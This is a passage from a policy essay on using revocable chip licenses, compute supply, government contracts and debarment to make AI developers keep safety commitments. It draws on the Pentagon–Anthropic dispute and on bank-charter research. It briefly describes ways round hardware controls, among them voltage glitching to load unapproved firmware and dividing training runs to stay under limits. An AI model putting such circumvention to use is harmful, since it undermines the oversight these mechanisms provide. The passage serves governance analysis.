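The device could also keep some baseline permissions after the license expired. These might cover small groups of chips, or particular models that the authority had already approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues point out that most chips used to run popular models could then operate without a license. An expired license would stop the developer from training its next model but not from serving its current customers, so the penalty would disrupt hospitals and businesses less.

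| Method | What the developer loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud suspension | Training and service run with that provider | Work on its own chips or with other providers |
| Refusal of new chips | Larger future training runs and room for more customers | Everything it can do with the chips it has |
| Expiry of a license for all uses | Training and service on licensed chips | Work on unlicensed chips |
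| Expiry of a license for large training runs | Future training on licensed chips | Current service and small experiments |

The issuer could be the chip's manufacturer, a national regulator or a group of governments. Petrie and colleagues describe versions that require signatures from any one government, a majority or all of them. The choice strongly affects how well the license works as a stake, because that depends on the gap between s, the chance of losing the license after a breach, and r, the chance of losing it without one.

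Suppose five governments decide independently. Each would refuse a well-behaved developer 10% of the time, for political reasons, and one that had broken its promise 80% of the time.

| Signatures needed out of five | Chance of losing the license without a breach (r) | Chance after a breach (s) | s − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001% | 33% | 33 points |
| Three | 0.9% | 94% | 93 points |
| Five | 41% | Almost 100% | 59 points |

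If one signature is enough, a developer that breaks its promise can usually find a government willing to overlook the breach. If all five governments must sign, any one of them can stop the developer for its own reasons. Requiring a majority avoids both problems in this example, but it works less well in practice because governments often follow their allies.

Developers could also lock their own chips, which Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. A developer would choose a rule and a period, such as no training runs above a certain size for a year, and the guarantee processor would enforce it. The developer could not cancel the rule early, and outsiders could verify that it was in place. If the lock worked, the developer could not break that promise on those chips, so nobody would need to hold a stake to secure it.

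A lock on a chip can enforce only promises that the processor can check. The processor could count the operations used in training, or require the developer to run a standard automated test. It couldn't detect whether the developer had taken a worrying test result seriously, or whether someone searching for flaws in software meant to fix them or exploit them. The developer might also stay below a limit on training operations by dividing one large system into several smaller models.

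### What nobody has built yet

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed off-switches inside chips as still needing research and development, and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their device is feasible, but they expect that developing a very secure enclosure and the software to verify complicated workloads will take several years.

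Changing the firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip, would be faster. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* estimated that this could take 12 months in the best case and could cover chips already sold. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest making each renewal depend on the developer showing auditors that it had used its chips as promised. But a skilled attacker with access to a chip can load unapproved firmware by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. A developer could also refuse the update unless the manufacturer or a law gave it a strong reason to accept.

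The designs leave most political questions open. Petrie, for example, says his paper doesn't cover how to decide who gets a license. The issuer's private keys would also be extremely valuable, because a thief could use them to issue unlimited licenses. If every copy of the keys were lost, all the chips that depended on them would permanently stop working. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key.

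For international use, governments would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices. Sampling one in every thousand would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, so they would also use cameras, inspectors and independent testing of every guarantee processor.

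### The cost of a pause in training

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a leading developer halted training for four months while everyone else kept their pace, open-weight models would roughly catch up with its best model, and closed rivals would presumably pass it sooner.

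This calculation assumes that the developer makes no progress during the halt, although its researchers could still think, write code and find better ways to use existing models. It also assumes that open-weight developers would not slow down, but they might if they learn partly by copying the leader's latest models.

In the earlier example, a developer's continuation value exceeded its salvage value by $600 billion. Suppose half of that difference depends on staying ahead of free models and disappears evenly over a four-month halt. Each month would cost the owners $75 billion, and the full halt $300 billion. If the holder has a 30% chance of detecting a breach and imposing the penalty, the threat of a four-month halt would deter breaches worth up to $90 billion. By comparison, the earlier upper estimate for the revenue lost in a 45-day suspension of service was about $8 billion.

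The fraction of one half is a guess. Customers also pay for reliability, support and software built around a particular model, and many would not leave as soon as a free model matched it. A developer short of capacity would also recover something by using its idle training chips to serve more customers. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) described Anthropic as having a severe compute deficit in May, so Anthropic could probably have used idle chips this way.

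A developer that has to halt training loses its lead only if its rivals keep going. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would use chip licenses, export controls and other measures to stop all training above a set size worldwide. This would incapacitate developers, but it would give no single developer much reason to keep its promises, since one that had kept them would have to stop as well.

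The holder of a penalty may also hesitate to use it if doing so would hand the lead to rivals. If the developer that broke its promise is still more careful than its closest rival, a long halt could make a catastrophe more likely. A shorter halt, lasting only until the developer runs the test it skipped, would avoid most of that problem but deter less.

### SpaceX's right to take back its computers

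The Memphis deal may include a condition that would make compute a stake. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The deal's announcement did not mention this right, Fortune could not establish whether it was in the contract, and neither company appears to have published such a clause.

SpaceX's regulatory filing in May confirmed a simpler right, which let either SpaceX or Anthropic end their Colossus lease agreements on 90 days' notice, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computers back "if compute gets super tight", as CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reported. The companies have since enlarged the deal, so the terms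 may have changed.

SpaceX could use a right like this against a developer that broke a safety commitment, since it would not have to give a reason. But Anthropic could also behave perfectly and still lose the computers because SpaceX wanted them for itself, which reduces the difference between s and r. The 90-day notice period weakens the threat further, because it might be long enough to finish a training run or find another supplier.

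### What suppliers gain and lose by acting

SpaceX would lose a lot of money by cutting Anthropic off. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month and provided about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, which cites Bloomberg for the percentage. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported that by November, Anthropic's filings showed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computers. The original rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the $818 million in revenue from SpaceX's whole AI business in the first quarter.

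SpaceX would lose less of this if it could rent the computers to somebody else. When compute is scarce, another customer would probably take them within weeks, so the supplier would lose little money by carrying out a threat to cut off a developer. But scarcity also gives the supplier more reason to take the computers back for its own use, whatever the developer has done.

A supplier that owns shares in a developer can lose more from a fall in their value than from lost rent. Google and Amazon are big shareholders in Anthropic and also supply it with compute. Microsoft, a major supplier to OpenAI, held roughly 27% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. If a supplier owned 10% of the developer in the example, a one-month halt in training would reduce the value of its stake by $7.5 billion, six times a month's rent at SpaceX's original rate. Such a supplier would much prefer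 to complain in private.

But SpaceX also has a reason to favor a halt at Anthropic, because it trains its own model, Grok, and a halt might send it some customers. The strength of that incentive has varied. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the data center to its others, which made it less useful for Grok. By November, SpaceX was earning more than half its money by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). If SpaceX's own models became more competitive, it would have more to gain from a rival's halt. A developer might then suspect that any accusation of a breach was an excuse.

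Actual cut-offs suggest that suppliers often act out of rivalry. After SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. The proposed last day was November 12, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its models with less than a week's notice. Neither supplier was responding to a broken safety commitment. These cases involved models instead of chips, but the customers depended on their suppliers in much the same way.

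Suppliers have also cut off customers under public pressure. In January 2021, shortly after the attack on the U.S. Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying that it had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians.

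Amazon and Microsoft were both enforcing their own terms, so suppliers do cut off customers for misconduct under their contracts. But Parler was a tiny part of Amazon's business, and Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli defense ministry. Neither case shows that a supplier would cut off a customer worth a third of its revenue over a safety test unknown to the public.

### What a developer would still have

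A developer with several suppliers can lose one and keep operating. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, for example, are worth up to about 13% of the $900 billion Anthropic has committed to computing power and infrastructure, though the contracts cover different periods, so this is only a rough guide to SpaceX's share of its capacity. The threat of losing access would be serious only if most suppliers acted together, and competing suppliers that agreed to boycott a customer might break antitrust law. A government could avoid that problem by ordering domestic suppliers to cut the developer off, but the developer might still rent capacity in a country with weaker rules.

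A cloud provider cannot suspend computers that the developer owns, and export controls and sales bans cannot take back chips it has already received. Stopping the use of a trained model is even harder. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a developer that lost most of its compute could probably keep serving its most profitable customers. If it had released the weights, other people could run the model on their own hardware.

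Technical progress also weakens any rule based on the amount of compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold for a license. Developers are also learning to train across scattered sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the technique makes a large training run less dependent on one big data center.

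Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier training, or longer if the industry grew more slowly. By this estimate, if manufacturers had started in December 2026, the changeover would end between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. A developer that expected to build its decisive system before then could do so on unlicensed chips.

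## Losing government business

A government doesn't need a licensing law or any control over chips to stop buying from a developer. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing them would cost it little directly. Anthropic could lose much more if the government also made its contractors stop using the company's products. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with this in 2026, but its aim was to make the company drop a safety commitment.

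### Ways to stop buying

The mildest step is to let a contract run out, which an agency can do without any particular reason. The agency can also terminate most contracts early for its own convenience, paying for the work done so far. If the company has failed to perform, the agency can terminate for default. After any of these steps, the company can still bid for other government work.

Suspension and debarment shut a company out of new contracts throughout the executive branch. FAR's *Subpart 9.4* (2026), part of the federal government's purchasing rules, lets an official debar a company after a conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, false statements or another offense that shows a lack of business integrity. Without a conviction or judgment, the official must show that a cause for debarment more likely than not exists. Causes include willfully failing to perform a contract and,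 as a catch-all, anything serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility" (roughly, whether the government can trust it as a supplier now).

The company has 30 days to respond to a proposed debarment, but it can't receive new contracts in the meantime. Suspension is a temporary measure during an investigation, and it requires only adequate evidence and a need to act immediately.

Both penalties have large exceptions. An agency head can keep buying from an excluded company by stating a compelling reason in writing. Existing contracts can continue, though normally without new work or extensions. Other contractors generally may not give an excluded company a subcontract above $45,000, but they can still buy off-the-shelf commercial items from it. A standard AI subscription might count as such an item, in which case a debarred developer could keep selling it to defense contractors.

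A supply-chain-risk designation is meant to close that gap by letting an agency keep a company's products out of sensitive systems, including the parts of those systems that other contractors supply.

| Step | What the agency needs | Usual length | Effect on other contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal | No particular reason | Until the company wins another contract | None |
| Termination | Its own convenience, or a failure to perform | The rest of the contract | None directly |
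| Suspension | Adequate evidence and a need for immediate action | Up to 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask, unless legal proceedings begin | No subcontracts above $45,000, except for off-the-shelf items |
| Debarment | A conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence | Generally no more than 3 years | The same as for suspension |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | A written finding that national security requires it | No end date in Anthropic's case | They must keep the product out of the work the order covers |

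### Protection and punishment

The regulation allows agencies to suspend or debar a company only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". The official therefore has to judge whether the company is trustworthy now. The regulation lists considerations such as whether the company reported its own misconduct, disciplined the people responsible and introduced better controls.

This makes debarment a weak stake, much as the threat of revoking a license is weaker when the developer first gets a chance to comply. A developer that earns $650 million a year from federal agencies would lose nearly $2 billion in revenue from a three-year debarment. But if it could avoid debarment by dismissing a manager and spending $50 million on new controls, it would have little to fear from getting caught.

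The rule has advantages too. A developer that can keep its contracts by confessing has a reason to report its own breaches, which outsiders might never discover. The rule also gives a company grounds to object if an official tries to debar it out of spite. It still leaves some room for severity, because the length of a debarment should match the seriousness of its cause. But an agency that wanted a fixed penalty for a broken safety promise would do better to write one into the contract.

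### What the developers sell to the government

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The table compares this maximum with a year's revenue, but Anthropic's agreement covered two years and the Pentagon did not have to spend the full amount.

| Developer | Approximate annual revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 0.3% |
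| OpenAI | $70 billion | 0.3% |
| Google (all of Alphabet) | $400 billion | 0.05% |
| xAI (SpaceX's AI business, at its rate in early 2026) | $3.3 billion | 6% |

The civilian agreements brought in almost no money. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, arranged access at a price per agency of $1 each for ChatGPT and Claude, 47 cents for Gemini and 42 cents for Grok. The developers presumably hoped that officials would get used to their products and pay more later.

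The companies also have government work beyond these agreements. Google and three other companies share a military cloud contract with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, launches military satellites and NASA's astronauts, so the government could threaten far more of the company's business than its sales of Grok. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that Anthropic's prospectus put revenue from government agencies at less than 1% of the total. On revenue of $65 billion a year, that is less than $650 million.

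The indirect losses could be several times larger. Anthropic told a court that the full restrictions could cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for Food and Drug Administration work unrelated to defense.

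Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic has since said it did lose billions in business, but no court has tested that figure. The company had good reason to make the damage sound large, and its revenue grew quickly throughout the dispute. Even if the designation cost it $3 billion on top of all its government revenue for a year, a 30% chance of that loss would deter only breaches worth less than about $1.1 billion to the company.

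### Anthropic's two limits

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's usage policy for Claude was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept those two.

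According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

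The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers later conceded that contractors could still use Claude for other work. They also conceded that the designation under one of the two laws involved didn't stop contractors from using Claude as a general tool to write military software.

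The Pentagon mainly argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Thayer (2026) defended that position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Officials also claimed that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to reflect the company's moral judgments.

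Anthropic answered that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against protected speech, given the company no chance to respond first and misread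 the law. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to pause the designation made under this law. MeriTalk quoted the judges as saying that Anthropic faced only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On September 25, the court upheld the designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

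The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning would apply to nearly any AI developer that puts limits on its models. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems better to me, since a buyer can decide in advance whether to accept an openly stated limit.

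Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

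At the start of December, one of Anthropic's designations was permanently blocked and the other was in force, and no decision on a rehearing had been reported. The designation still in force lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

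On November 20, the day after Anthropic's first day of trading, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint goes well beyond the two limits described in the court record.

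### A stake that rewards breaking a promise

Anthropic saw its limits on use as a kind of safety commitment, and the government threatened the company for keeping them. In the earlier condition for a believable promise, such a threat adds to G, the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose dropping the limits would save Anthropic a $100 million contract, but customers and employees would punish it with a $2 billion loss. A company that cared only about money would keep its promise. If the government then threatened it with a further $3 billion loss for keeping the limits, the company would do better to break the promise.

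Anthropic's refusal suggests that its managers valued the limits more than what they expected to lose, which makes their other promises somewhat more believable. But they may also have expected a court to block the restrictions, or customers to reward the company for standing firm. The threat might work better on other developers. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had ever raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

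The threat was badly designed even for the Pentagon's purpose, because giving in might not have spared Anthropic the penalties. Judge Lin read one government filing as conceding that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have been enough, since officials would still have worried that Anthropic might secretly alter the model. However, officials kept negotiating, and on March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

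A limit on military use is different from a promise to test a model for catastrophic risks, and an official might support the testing while opposing the limit. But the same agencies would control the developer's government business in both cases. If the developer depended heavily on that business, they could more easily pressure it to keep its safety commitments or to abandon them.

### BP and other excluded suppliers

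The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. In November 2012, two weeks after BP agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts, citing a lack of business integrity. BP kept its existing contracts. The agency lifted the suspension after about 15 months, when BP signed a five-year agreement that required ethics and safety measures and an independent auditor. Within a week BP was bidding for new drilling leases in the Gulf.

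The suspension came 31 months after the explosion, so it was no faster than damages. The government had reasons to act earlier. An earlier explosion, at a BP refinery in Texas, killed 15 workers in 2005, and BP subsidiaries pleaded guilty to crimes over that accident and a 2006 pipeline leak in Alaska. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported in May 2010 that officials had been considering a wider debarment before the rig exploded. The possibility of losing federal business had evidently not made BP careful enough. It is also hard to say whether the suspension improved BP's conduct afterwards, because the plea agreement over the rig explosion separately required safety and ethics monitors.

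Agencies seem reluctant to exclude large suppliers. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, examined 43 of the largest federal contractors in 2002. They had paid about $3.4 billion in fines, settlements and other penalties since 1990, but agencies had suspended or debarred only one, for five days. This doesn't prove favoritism, since some companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and others may have reformed.

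Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence*, found that when news broke that the government was investigating a defense contractor for fraud, the contractor's share price fell much less if it was one of the hundred largest. Investors may have expected the government to treat large contractors leniently, but a fraud of a given size also matters less to a bigger company.

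Large suppliers sometimes lose government business. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units because employees had obtained Lockheed Martin's documents while the two companies were competing to build rockets. The suspension lasted 20 months, and the Air Force moved about $1 billion of launches to Lockheed Martin. Boeing's other divisions could still sell to the government.

*An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (Auriol and Søreide, 2017) uses a theoretical model to explain when exclusion from government contracts should deter corruption. In the model, exclusion has little effect in a very competitive market, where suppliers expect little profit from future contracts. It can work where there are few suppliers, but removing one makes it easier for the rest to collude. The handful of frontier AI developers fit the second case, although most of their profits come from private customers.

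Employment law offers better evidence that government business can change conduct. From 1965 until Trump revoked it in 2025, an executive order required federal contractors to follow anti-discrimination rules throughout the company, and larger ones to have affirmative action plans. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller 2017) compares workplaces that came under these rules at different times. Five years after a workplace first came under them, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and it kept growing even after the rules stopped applying. The study can't separate the fear of losing contracts from the effect of inspections and paperwork. Changing hiring also costs a company much less than delaying a frontier model.

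### Naming a safety framework in a contract

A contract could make a developer's published safety framework binding by attaching a dated copy. The developer could still revise the public version, but it would remain bound by the attached copy. The developer would also have to certify before each release that it had run the tests the framework required, and to let an independent auditor check this.

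A developer that breached the contract could first have to notify the agency, which would place no new orders until the developer had run the missing test. If the developer missed a deadline for running it, the agency would terminate the contract for default and refer the company for possible debarment. Willful failure to perform a contract is already a ground for debarment, so Congress would not have to create a new one. If the developer had lied in its certification to get paid, and the lie was material to the payment, the government could also sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses.

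The clause would need to cover more than the models the agency buys, because a developer might sell the government a carefully tested model while skipping tests on a more dangerous one it uses only internally. The employment rules are a precedent for conditions that cover a whole company, though a court might ask what an internal AI model has to do with a contract for office software.

No government appears to have published a contract that depends on a developer keeping its own frontier safety framework. European public buyers can come close by using model clauses, updated in 2025, that require suppliers of high-risk AI to maintain a risk-management system. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report incidents.

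The nearest American example is an executive order from July 2025 that requires federal contracts for language models to include principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If a developer doesn't comply after a reasonable time to fix the problem, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the developer for removing the model. The same structure would work for a safety framework if an administration wanted one. So far, the Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", which would conflict with any framework that limits what customers may do with a model.

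## What revocable permissions have done in banking, auditing and aircraft manufacture

No government has publicly revoked an AI developer's permission for breaking a safety commitment, so evidence on how well the threat of revocation works must come from older industries. Banks with more to lose seem to take somewhat less risk. But authorities rarely close large firms and usually restrict them instead. The auditor Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002, is the best-known exception.

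### Why a valuable charter should make a bank careful

A bank needs a charter, which is a government's permission to take deposits. The bank's charter value is the future profit it would lose if the government closed it, and is much like the gap between V and S for an AI developer. Banks also resemble judgment-proof developers because government deposit insurance covers most of any loss beyond what the owners have invested.

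Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, modeled the bank's choice. In each period it picks either a prudent investment or a gamble, which earns less on average but pays more if it succeeds. A regulator then inspects the books and closes any bank that can't repay its depositors. Let θ be the chance that the gamble succeeds, δ the value today of a dollar next period, and V the present value of all the profits of a bank that never gambles. The bank stays prudent if

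extra expected profit from gambling this period ≤ (1 − θ) × δ × V.

The right-hand side is the chance of failure times the value the bank would lose. The condition resembles the earlier one for a believable promise, except that here the regulator detects only the insolvency that follows the gamble, never the gamble. The threat of closure is therefore closer to damages than to a penalty for breaking a rule.

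Suppose a prudent bank earns $10 million a year, δ is 0.95 and the gamble fails 20% of the time. V is then $200 million, and the bank will turn down any gamble that adds less than $38 million to its expected profit. If competition cuts its profit to $2 million a year, V falls to $40 million, and the bank will take a gamble that adds $8 million. Hellmann and colleagues show that without regulation, strong enough competition for deposits leads every bank to gamble.

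The usual remedy is to make owners put more of their own money into the bank, which works like a posted bond because they lose it if the bank fails. But capital is expensive, so requiring more of it lowers the bank's future profits and makes its charter less valuable. Hellmann and colleagues find that if banks are patient enough, the loss of charter value outweighs the effect of having more of the owners' money at risk, and the requirement makes gambling more attractive. They would combine capital rules with a ceiling on deposit interest rates to keep charters valuable.

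A government that required both a license and a bond from AI developers could run into the same problem. Suppose a $100 billion bond costs a developer $6 billion a year more than the bond earns. At 5% interest, that yearly cost is worth $120 billion today, so it would reduce the value of the license by that amount. Even with the $100 billion bond at stake, the developer would have $20 billion less to lose overall.

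### What banks did when their charters lost value

American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition had made bank charters less valuable. Many states had restricted how many branches a bank could open, banks could not expand across state lines, and federal rules limited the interest they could pay. As these restrictions eased and money market funds began to compete for savings, banks had less future profit to protect.

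An earlier version of the paper (Keeley, 1988) pooled data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Keeley measured charter value by dividing the market value of a company's assets by their book value. He measured risk by the company's capital and by the interest it paid on large certificates of deposit, whose holders demand higher interest from a bank that is more likely to fail. Companies with more valuable charters held more capital and paid lower interest, consistent with his argument.

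Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, estimated the size of the effect from later data, using 938 yearly observations of more than 100 bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994. They measured risk by how much a company's share price moved from week to week. A company whose charter value equaled 5% of its assets was about 18% less risky than a similar company with no charter value.

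These safer companies held more capital and spread their loans across more kinds of borrower. They did not lend less overall or make fewer business loans, which are relatively risky. Demsetz and colleagues suggest that changing the kinds of loans a bank makes is costly. A valuable license might similarly lead an AI developer to take cheap precautions, such as better monitoring, but not to delay a profitable model.

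A correlation like this can mislead. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, notes that share prices usually become more volatile when they fall, and a fall also lowers measured charter value. Volatility and charter value would therefore move in opposite directions even if no banker cared about the charter. Market value also includes the government's guarantee, which is worth most to the riskiest banks. Gan called the earlier results inconclusive because some changed with the years studied and others didn't fit the behavior of well-capitalized banks.

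Gan's own test used the Texas property slump of the 1980s. Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and new tax rules made property a worse investment, and by the end of 1987 Houston house prices were more than 30% below their 1984 level. Texas savings institutions, which mostly made home loans, lost their current profits through no choice of their own. Theory predicts that after such a shock, institutions with good prospects will play safe and those with poor prospects will gamble. Gan found this pattern, and also found that institutions facing less competition had more valuable charters.

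A nineteenth-century rule provides even cleaner evidence. Opening a national bank took twice as much of the owners' money in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. In *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) used that threshold to compare banks in otherwise similar places. Where competitors could enter more easily, banks took more risk and were more likely to default. They also lent more, and the local economy grew more, so protecting charters from competition slowed growth.

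A more valuable charter does not always make a bank more cautious. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, followed 626 bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003. Average charter values rose substantially, yet their effect on risk weakened. One likely reason is that banks had built up much more capital by then. A bank that is very unlikely to fail has little reason to become safer, however valuable its charter. AI developers might likewise ignore the threat of losing a license worth hundreds of billions of dollars if they thought revocation was very unlikely.

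Economists also disagree about whether competition makes banks less safe. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* contrasts Keeley's view with a model by Boyd and De Nicoló, in which banks with little competition charge higher interest on loans. That may push borrowers into riskier projects, which makes the banks riskier too. This objection depends on how borrowers behave and doesn't obviously apply to AI. Overall, the evidence supports the idea that firms protect a valuable permission, but the effect is moderate and seems to depend on how close the firm is to losing that permission.

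### Insolvent banks that stayed open

Hellmann and colleagues' model assumes that the regulator always closes an insolvent bank, but real regulators have often failed to. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the American savings industry's combined shortfall at $110 billion by 1980, measured at market prices. Regulators still let hundreds of insolvent institutions stay open during the 1980s, partly because the insurance fund could not afford to repay all their depositors. The owners had no equity left to lose, which gave them a strong incentive to gamble. Hellmann and colleagues cite an estimate that the crisis cost $180 billion, or 3.2% of a year's national income.

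Congress responded in 1991 by requiring regulators to act early, in steps that depend on how far a bank's capital has fallen. But regulators can do this only if the bank's accounts are accurate, and Furlong and Kwan note that problems in measuring capital and risk undermine the rule. The law also allows officials to protect a bank's creditors if its failure would seriously damage the economy. The Treasury secretary must agree, as must two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the deposit insurer's board.

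AI regulators have no equivalent of the capital ratio, a single number for judging when a firm has become too dangerous to leave alone. They would also have less time to act, because a failing bank usually declines over months, while an AI developer's gamble might cause a catastrophe before anyone inspected it. Insurance repays a failed bank's depositors, but no fund could reverse such a catastrophe.

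### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

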